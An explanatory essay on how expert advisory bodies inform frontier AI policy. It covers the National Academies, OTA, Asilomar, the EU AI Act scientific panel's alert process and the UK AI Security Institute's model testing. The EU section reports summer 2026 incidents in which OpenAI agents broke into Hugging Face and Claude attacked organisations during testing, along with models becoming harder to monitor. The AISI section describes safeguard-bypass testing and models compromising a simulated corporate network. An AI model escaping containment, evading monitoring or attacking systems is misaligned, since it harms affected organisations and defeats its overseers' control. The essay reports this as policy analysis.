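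The National Academies give the public 20 days to comment on provisional members (*Provide Comments on a Project*). Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest that the study could directly and predictably affect. Holdings below $15,000 do not count, but any current pay from an affected company does. The Academies can make an exception if they cannot find an available expert without a conflict, but they must disclose it. A current OpenAI employee would normally be ineligible for a study of rules for frontier models. Someone who had left OpenAI a year earlier and sold their shares could serve, but their old job would be on the public record. POGO (2021) urged the Academies to ask members for more information about their interests and to publish more of it.

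Outside experts then review the draft, and the committee does not know their names. The sponsor cannot receive the report until the review is over, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*.

These studies take time. Congress ordered a study of AI and jobs in January 2021, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the final report is dated 2025. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, lists that report with another from 2025 on AI in biotechnology, which found that no AI tool could yet design a new virus from scratch. Later that year, researchers in California used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, although they started from a known virus.

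For AI and cybersecurity, the Academies used a quicker format, the rapid expert consultation, with three authors instead of a full committee. On 11 May 2026, D'Amico (2026) wrote in *Securing AI Systems* that she expected the result "in the coming months", and it came out on 24 June. Nadya Bliss, one of the three authors, told ASU News (*AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*, 2026) that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at finding software flaws, appeared while they were working on it.

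Bliss, England and Vigna (2026), in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, and AI speeds up finding it, writing code to exploit it and tricking staff. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems without breaking them, which is harder to speed up. They also found no widely accepted way to measure AI's abilities in cybersecurity. They think limits on access to the best models and on chip exports could gain some time, but would not work for long as capable models spread around the world.

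They are more hopeful about the longer run. AI that continuously searches for and fixes flaws could give defenders a lasting advantage, because they can see their own systems better than an attacker can. The consultation gives no date for this change, and Bliss said its timing depends on investment, incentives and coordination between government and companies.

The consultation's speed came with limits. Its National Academies terms of reference ruled out formal findings, recommendations and policy advice. According to the National Academies, five outside experts reviewed it but did not see the final draft, and its three authors are responsible for the content. A family philanthropic fund paid for it (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). This kept the government from influencing the question, but it also meant that no agency had requested the consultation. Bliss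 wants rapid assessments of AI to become continuous.

It is not clear who would pay for these studies. The National Academies lost more than 50 federal contracts in 2025 and cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000 (Zhang, 2026, *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*). In July 2026, days after the Academies published a report on climate science, Trump ordered officials to consider barring them from all federal funding (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*).

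Scientific American reported that the National Academy of Sciences withdrew a climate chapter from a manual for judges after criticism from Trump and other Republicans. In their published principles, the Academies promise not to remove past reports that have passed their review. They published the manual jointly with the Federal Judicial Center, which had already dropped the chapter in February. The withdrawal will still make it harder for the Academies to persuade people that political pressure does not affect their work.

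### Federally funded research centres

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a non-profit laboratory or institute that works for US agencies under long-term contract. Los Alamos and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory are examples. The sponsoring agency sets the tasks and pays for them. Contracts usually last up to five years and can be renewed. The agency can give the centre secret information and companies' confidential data that it would not show an ordinary contractor. In return, the centre accepts limits on outside work and does not compete with private firms. The sponsor generally controls what the centre may publish.

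These terms protect a centre from industry much better than from its sponsor. The difference matters for a proposal by Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on classified testing of AI models, the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to write the tests and decides which models cross the threshold, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in four existing centres, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

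A developer that volunteered a model would give one of the centres access to it. The centre would test the model on isolated computers and send the Pentagon a classified report listing each threshold as exceeded, not exceeded or undetermined. The director of the NSA would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work similarly when it buys cloud computing, with accredited assessors examining a service's security and officials deciding whether to accept the risk.

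Liu's summary says the centres would assess the government's "evaluation standards", but under the detailed plan the same agencies would write the benchmarks and the centres would only apply them. If a benchmark measured the wrong skill, a centre could apply it perfectly and still clear a dangerous model. An outside check on the benchmarks would be a separate job, such as comparing the scores with what models had done in real attacks.

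The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The work would cover 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, so each would cost roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million after the first year. It would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1 per cent of the total that Congress allows the Pentagon's centres. Liu calls this staffing estimate very general and hypothetical, because the Pentagon does not publish the figures needed for a better one.

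An extra organisation would also take up time in a process that gives the government at most 30 days with a model before its first release to selected partners. Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Congress's auditors have criticised the Pentagon's use of such centres, citing weak oversight and contracts awarded without competition. Liu replies that these are problems of management and cost, not technical quality.

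Independence is a harder problem, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would pay for the tests, and the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses works for the NSA itself. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them better than having no outside assessor. That is probably true for catching technical errors, but a centre would be less likely to challenge a decision its sponsor badly wanted. Because the reports would be secret, developers and the public could not tell whether it had challenged one.

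The Commerce Department's testing centre could do the work instead, but Liu argues that its budget is too small and that it is outside the group of security agencies the order relies on. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department to address the staff shortage, because an FFRDC could compete with industry for researchers.

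### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress also wanted experts who did not work for the president. It had learned from the disputes over missile defence and the supersonic transport how much it depended on the administration's own analysis, and in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office. Most requests for studies came from the chairs of congressional committees, and the board decided which studies to start and approved the release of the reports. Staff with clearances could use secret material, and the office published what it could.

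By its last years the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million. It brought in outside experts and interested groups to advise on each study but did not require them to agree. Its reports usually set out several options and their consequences without choosing one, much as Pielke's honest broker would.

One of its most useful studies was about lie detectors. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to test many more federal employees, and a House committee asked the office whether the tests worked. Its review found some evidence for using them in investigations of particular crimes but very little for screening a whole workforce. Screening is difficult partly because so few of the people tested are lying. If 10 employees in 1,000 are lying and the test is right 90 per cent of the time, it will catch nine liars and wrongly accuse 99 honest people. The administration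 shelved much of its plan in 1984, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors.

Other studies drew hostility. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, wrote in a paper for the office that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. Reagan had just launched a programme to build one. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office sent it to outside reviewers and then stood by it.

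Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Critics said the Office of Technology Assessment's reports often took too long to help with a vote and that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives also thought the office was biased, partly because of its missile defence studies. Several Republicans defended it, including Amo Houghton of New York, and the House voted to keep a smaller version. The final budget did not fund it, and the office closed in September 1995 after publishing about 750 reports. Its two-party board had made it hard to call the office partisan, but only twelve members of Congress sat on the board, and the rest had less reason to defend the office.

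Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so reviving the office would mainly require money. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, tried several times. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million to restart it, but the Senate did not agree. Congress instead encouraged its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to expand its work on technology, and the GAO set up a dedicated science team the same year. The team has since published assessments of AI, though the GAO's main job is checking how agencies spend money.

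### The California report, from request to law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and undergo yearly audits. At the same time he asked three people for a report on how the state should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Newsom chose them himself, and Li had publicly opposed the bill. The three had no legal power to demand evidence from companies, and nobody was legally required to answer them.

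The group published a draft in March 2025 and asked for comments. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the vetoed bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many claims about catastrophic AI risk. The group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report drew on published research, simulations and the history of other industries, and set out eight principles without backing any particular bill. Its main argument was that the public knows too little about how companies build and test their models, and that the state should make companies disclose more and make it possible for others to check what they disclose.

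State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a narrower bill, SB 53, in the legislature. In July he expanded it, drawing on the report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| What the report favoured | What the act does |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices and tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
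| Disclosure of how companies acquire training data | Nothing, though a separate 2024 law requires a summary |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects employees whose job is to deal with the most serious risks |
| Evaluation by third parties | Developers must describe any outside testing but need not arrange it |
| Legal protection for outside evaluators | Nothing |
| Reporting of harm after release | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
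| Thresholds that the state can adapt | Covers models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year; a state department suggests updates annually |

The act follows the report most closely on disclosure and least on verification. Wiener's July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. A company can therefore publish a detailed safety framework and remain the main judge of its own compliance, although the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The reporting rules are also narrower than the report's idea of tracking the harm models do in practice, because they cover only a short list of very serious incidents.

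It is hard to say how much the report shaped California's act. SB 1047, Wiener's first bill, had already included whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The report probably mattered more because it gave Newsom, who had rejected that bill, credible grounds for signing the second. His office said that the act built on the report's recommendations. Unlike the acid rain programme's final report, it also arrived in time for a legislator to amend his bill. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a similar law after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

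## Expert panels with a formal role in regulation

Some rules require an agency to consult a scientific panel before it makes certain decisions, as the United States did for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Others require an agency to deal with a panel's warnings by a deadline, as the European Union has just started doing for AI. Both kinds leave officials less freedom than they have when they simply ask for advice. Newsom could have ignored the report he requested on frontier AI, just as Nixon ignored Garwin's review of the supersonic transport.

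### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of them feared that an altered strain could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had put off one of his own experiments for this reason, to investigate. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the two kinds of experiment that worried them most. Nobody could enforce the pause, but researchers appear to have kept to it.

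The letter also called for an international conference. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Journalists could attend if they published nothing until it was over. On the last evening, lawyers pointed out that a laboratory worker who fell ill might sue, which reportedly made the scientists more cautious. The next day a large majority voted to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, and not to do the most dangerous experiments.

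### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In his letter, Berg had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. The resulting Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar closed. Critics complained that an early draft of its guidelines was weaker than what the conference had agreed, so the committee tightened it. The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

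The committee classified experiments by where the DNA came from and what it might do. Each class needed a level of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed careful practices, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Most classes also needed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For example, copying monkey DNA, which might carry viruses that could infect people, required either a P4 laboratory with weakened bacteria or a P3 laboratory with even weaker ones. Frog DNA generally needed only P2 and the less weakened bacteria. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. Most of these levels were educated guesses, because nobody had yet measured the risks.

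A safety committee at each university checked ordinary projects, and unusual ones went to the national committee. The NIH director made the final decisions, but under a 1978 revision the director had to consult the national committee and invite public comment before allowing a banned experiment or changing the containment rules. Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee had no such formal role in the decision about the hydrogen bomb.

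Researchers followed the guidelines, which were not law, largely because the NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. A researcher who broke them could lose the grant, and the university could lose its other NIH money for the same kind of work, so universities had a reason to police their own staff. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the gene for insulin used a tool that the committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again. Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor, lost federal grants in 1981 after trying gene therapy on two patients abroad without permission.

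At first nearly all the committee's members were scientists, and some worked in the field they were regulating. The NIH soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. At the end of 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, enlarged the committee to 25 members and brought in more people who knew about law, public health and the environment. The university committees also had to include outsiders.

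When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped such work and asked a board of residents to study it. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with a few extra precautions. This is some evidence that non-scientists can judge a technical risk if they have enough time and can question experts on both sides.

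The rules were relaxed quickly. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to become dangerous, and experiments on mice supported this. Revisions from 1979 onwards lowered the containment levels and exempted most routine work. In 1982 the committee considered making the guidelines voluntary, but decided to keep them mandatory for the laboratories they covered. Starting with strict rules made it fairly easy to relax them, because each change could be based on evidence.

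The NIH rules did not bind private firms such as Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, which started in 1976 and did not depend on NIH grants. Between 1976 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone, but passed none of them, partly because many scientists lobbied against a law. In 1980 the NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme under which the committee would review their plans and keep their trade secrets confidential. Many companies took part, since an accident would have brought lawsuits and probably legislation. Cambridge passed an ordinance that applied the NIH rules to all genetic engineering research in the city, whoever paid for it. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money privately, so grant conditions would give a government even less hold over them than the NIH had over Genentech.

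### Did the scientists define the problem too narrowly?

Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents, a problem that molecular biologists could claim to know how to solve. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. Sheldon Krimsky, who joined the committee as one of its new public-interest members, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that this narrow definition of the problem shaped everything that followed. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright added that competition between laboratories, and later between companies, helped drive the relaxation of the rules.

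A court case supported part of this criticism. The committee's work centred on laboratory safety, but in 1983 it and the NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and in 1985 an appeals court kept the test on hold because the NIH had not properly considered how the bacteria might affect the environment.

Berg defended the narrow agenda in *Nature* in 2008, writing that there had been too little time for the wider questions and that taking them on would have made agreement much harder. The public debated them afterwards. Nobody has traced an epidemic or any other serious public harm to the experiments the committee regulated, though that may be because the danger was small. Berg also doubted that the method would work as well for later disputes. Most of the scientists at Asilomar worked for public institutions and could speak without worrying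 about an employer's profits, which is true of far fewer experts on frontier AI.

The critics seem right about who set the agenda, and the defenders seem right about the result for laboratory safety. The committee later reviewed gene therapy for many years, until the NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual experiments and replaced it in 2019.

### The bird flu papers

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on biological research that others could misuse. Its members were outside experts, mostly scientists, and its advice was not binding. The board usually had a harder job than the committee, which reviewed experiments before they happened. In the board's best-known case, the research was already finished.

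In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. Supporters thought the findings would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, while opponents feared that someone would use them to cause a pandemic. The government asked the board to read the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December the board unanimously recommended that both journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

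The journals agreed to wait on condition that the government found a way to give the missing details to researchers who needed them, but the government could not find a practical one. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this type of experiment, and the pause lasted a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

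The board met again at the end of March. It read revised papers, questioned their authors and heard a secret briefing from the intelligence agencies. This time it voted unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of the Dutch one. Members who had changed their minds said the new versions made the risks look smaller and the benefits clearer. The Dutch government still required the Dutch team to apply for an export licence. Both papers came out by June.

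Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, wrote to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. NIH officials rejected this. The board had new evidence, which may explain its change of mind, but the agency that had funded the research was also organising the review. In 2014, after the board had gone well over a year without a meeting, the NIH replaced eleven of its longest-serving members, describing this as routine.

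The timing limited what the board could achieve. By the time it read the papers, reviewers had copies and one team had already described its results at a conference. The board's first recommendation also depended on a system for sharing secrets, which did not exist. Advisers on AI would have the same problem if a company waited until the week before release to ask them whether to publish a model's weights. They would have much more influence if they could comment while the company was planning the model, or if the law already offered an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

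### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives scientists a formal role after a model is built. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, cover all frontier models. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and the Act requires a scientific panel of independent experts to support the office. The panel advises on how to test models and which of them pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It can also help national authorities, and it can warn the AI Office about a model without being asked. A separate UN panel on AI reviews research for governments and has no role in enforcement.

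The European Commission chooses the panel's members. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, each appointed for a renewable two-year term. Every EU country, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, should have between one and three members if suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The panel recommends a chair, whom the Commission appoints.

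Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing models, cyberattacks or measuring computing power. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also barred them from being employees or contractors of any AI provider, both when they applied and during their term. The Commission publishes the declarations of interests, which cover jobs, consultancies and research funding over the previous five years, as well as current investments.

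Someone who has left an AI company can therefore serve, and at least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. The rule on contracts refers to the expert, and experts declare support for their organisation separately on the declaration form. The Commission will have to judge how close a tie through an expert's organisation can be. A much stricter rule would exclude many people who have tested frontier models themselves.

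These terms protect the panel from companies better than from the AI Office. The office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid only for work on tasks that the AI Office has requested. A member who prepares a warning on their own initiative would probably receive only expenses.

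The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, the most the rules allow. Its membership list includes 11 from outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed the California report. Most members are academics. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. He works at a Cambridge research centre where four other members work or used to work, according to the University of Cambridge. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. The independence rules would exclude Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who sits on Trump's science council. Companies can give their views through a separate Advisory Forum.

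### How an alert would work

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground could matter for a model that was trained with less computing power than the legal threshold but has similar abilities to models above it.

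Suppose two members test a model already on sale in Europe and find that it can help beginners break into hospital computers. They can start work on an alert without permission. The public version shows only part of the problem, so they want the developer's internal test results. The panel cannot demand these itself, but the rapporteur, the member leading the work, can ask the AI Office to request them with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.

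If the office agrees, the Commission asks the developer for the documents. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may read them, and only for a limited time. The full panel then votes on the alert, which needs a majority of all members, or 31 votes. Most members would have to rely on a colleague's account of evidence they could not see. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company.

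The panel sends the alert through a secure system, and the AI Office again has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, so a request for more information delays the start. The Commission's rules do not require the office to explain a decision to close an alert, although it must explain a refusal to request documents. The rules also require the panel's opinions to be public, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but do not clearly require alerts to be public. The office could therefore close an unwelcome alert without the public hearing about it.

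If the AI Office takes the warning seriously, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on what follows. The Commission can ask the developer for more information or test the model itself, and it may hire independent experts, including panel members, to do the testing. A developer that refuses access can face a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the test raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. Where necessary, it can also tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.

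The office may talk to the developer before requesting any of this, and the Commission can make promises the developer gives in those talks legally binding. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify the model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

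The panel's rules set no deadline for any of these later steps, and the hospitals in this example would remain exposed in the meantime. *Recital 163*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but the Act itself provides only that the European Commission "may" use its powers. The panel can make the AI Office consider a danger within about two weeks, but it cannot stop a release. Developers do not have to wait for its advice before releasing a model, whereas the NIH director had to ask the committee before allowing a banned experiment.

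### The panel's first six months

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel's first urgent business came from escapes by AI agents that summer, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, about loss of control, AI that improves itself and the difficulty of monitoring new models.

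The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked how often models had escaped, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This work is useful, and the panel could do it quickly because drafting good questions requires expertise but doesn't require a vote.

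Members met in person for the first time on 23 November and discussed what to prioritise in studying evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert or published an opinion by early December 2026. An alert about the summer's escapes might have added little, since the AI Office was already investigating them. The panel will be easier to judge when it warns about something the office has missed or would prefer not to pursue.

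Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of the two companies. These could open in December or January, although the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies. Both companies' models escaped during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. Civil society groups and several researchers have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers and to check developers' claims rather than rely on them. The Commission can open these investigations without an alert, in which case the panel's rules do not require it to appoint any of the 60 experts to advise on them.

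## The UK AI Security Institute: a research body inside a ministry

The EU's scientific panel has a legal role in regulation, but its members have other jobs and no laboratory of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, has more than 100 technical staff, who often test the newest models before release. But no law entitles them to see a model, and they cannot stop a company from selling one.

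### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made large AI models famous, Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on them. The plan copied the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce, whose chair, a venture capitalist, reported directly to the prime minister. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, who reported both to him and to the technology secretary. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. These investments were an obvious conflict of interest, but also part of the reason he knew the field. He had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI".

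By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and had a seven-person advisory board that included both scientists and security officials. Among the members were Yoshua Bengio, the former OpenAI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Sunak had already secured a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research.

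In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave three reasons for having a public body: companies tested their own models to no common standard, officials could not write good rules for a technology they did not understand, and only a government could run tests that depend on secret knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model would really help someone make a nerve agent, testers need to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and governments keep that information secret.

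The institute inherited the taskforce's safety research, while the science ministry kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services. This avoided the worst of the Atomic Energy Commission's problem, because the testers did not have to promote what they tested, although their ministry still did.

### The new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a copy of the announcement published by the trade body ADS Group. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute would not work on freedom of speech,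 and bias, part of its original remit, received much less attention.

Ten days later Kyle defended the change as part of the government's plan for economic growth, saying that growth was impossible without dealing with the risks of AI (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Some critics thought the institute was moving too close to the military. The AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, arguing that frontier models could themselves endanger national security because attackers can exploit weaknesses in them (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

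The change narrowed the institute's work less than some people feared. It still studied whether humans could lose control of AI systems, which is the main subject of the letter it sent to the prime minister in November 2026. People worried about discrimination by AI had more reason for concern, because no other government body has comparable technical staff to study it.

### Staff, money and legal status

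The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister. It advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, and its staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. The directors are now Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI when the institute began.

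In 2025 the institute's budget was about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, for example, this would add £40 million a year to the institute's budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to security incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had increased the pressure on governments to regulate.

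The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. The institute does not receive these credits, but its ministers will have another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose products it tests.

Parliament has never passed a law creating the institute. A minister can therefore change its name, remit or leadership without a vote, as Kyle did with the name and remit in 2025.

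### How the institute tests a model

Before testing a model, the institute needs the company's agreement. Some agreements are formal, such as a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research, but a memorandum of this kind states intent, and a court would not normally enforce it. The company then gives the testers access to a nearly finished version of the model, usually through its own computers so that the weights stay with the company.

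Testers often ask for a version of a model without its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. They use it to learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. In separate tests, they try to bypass the safeguards to see how long it takes.

The institute tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, act without supervision, or change people's minds. Some tests are lists of questions, while others give the model software tools and a long task. The institute also runs studies with people. In a December 2025 report, it found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

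Developers get the results first so that they can fix problems before release. Ministers and security agencies also see them. The institute publishes only a selection, because full details of a successful attack might help criminals and because companies share information in confidence. In its first published tests, in May 2024, it gave five models colour names instead of their real ones. It now often names models, and it identified GPT-5.5 as the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

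The institute does not certify models as safe, and the company alone decides whether to release one.

A company that declines to take part faces no legal penalty. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access before release, despite the promises of the previous year. Access then improved unevenly. According to *Time* magazine, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking a public commitment on safety.

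When a company refuses, the institute can still test the model after release, as any customer could. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It recently found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyberattacks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such tests help predict when a dangerous ability will spread, but they come too late to influence the release, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

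### The test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the institute published one of its most alarming results. It had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's staff spent five months building and securing the network with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

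The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulation with no deliberate way in and stronger defences than an earlier one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the earlier simulation in April, but that one had weak defences and a route that the testers had left open on purpose.

Each model started on a computer on the network, loaded with hacking tools, but had no password for any of the company's accounts. Its goal was to take control of the Windows machines in the research division and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. The testers gave it no help beyond this goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical time and cost for the two models that succeeded.

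| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs; a technical fault ended the twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

Headlines focused on the fastest run, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. How the two models got in was probably more significant. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier simulations.

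The result has many limits, most of which the institute listed itself. The model's safeguards were off, so members of the public using the released model would not get the same help. The network had automatic protection but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid getting caught. One important Windows defence was switched off because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the model less to search but also removed some ways in.

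The testers also made a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. In effect, the models began with a foothold that a real attacker would have had to gain. The next version will test breaking into the network separately from moving around inside it.

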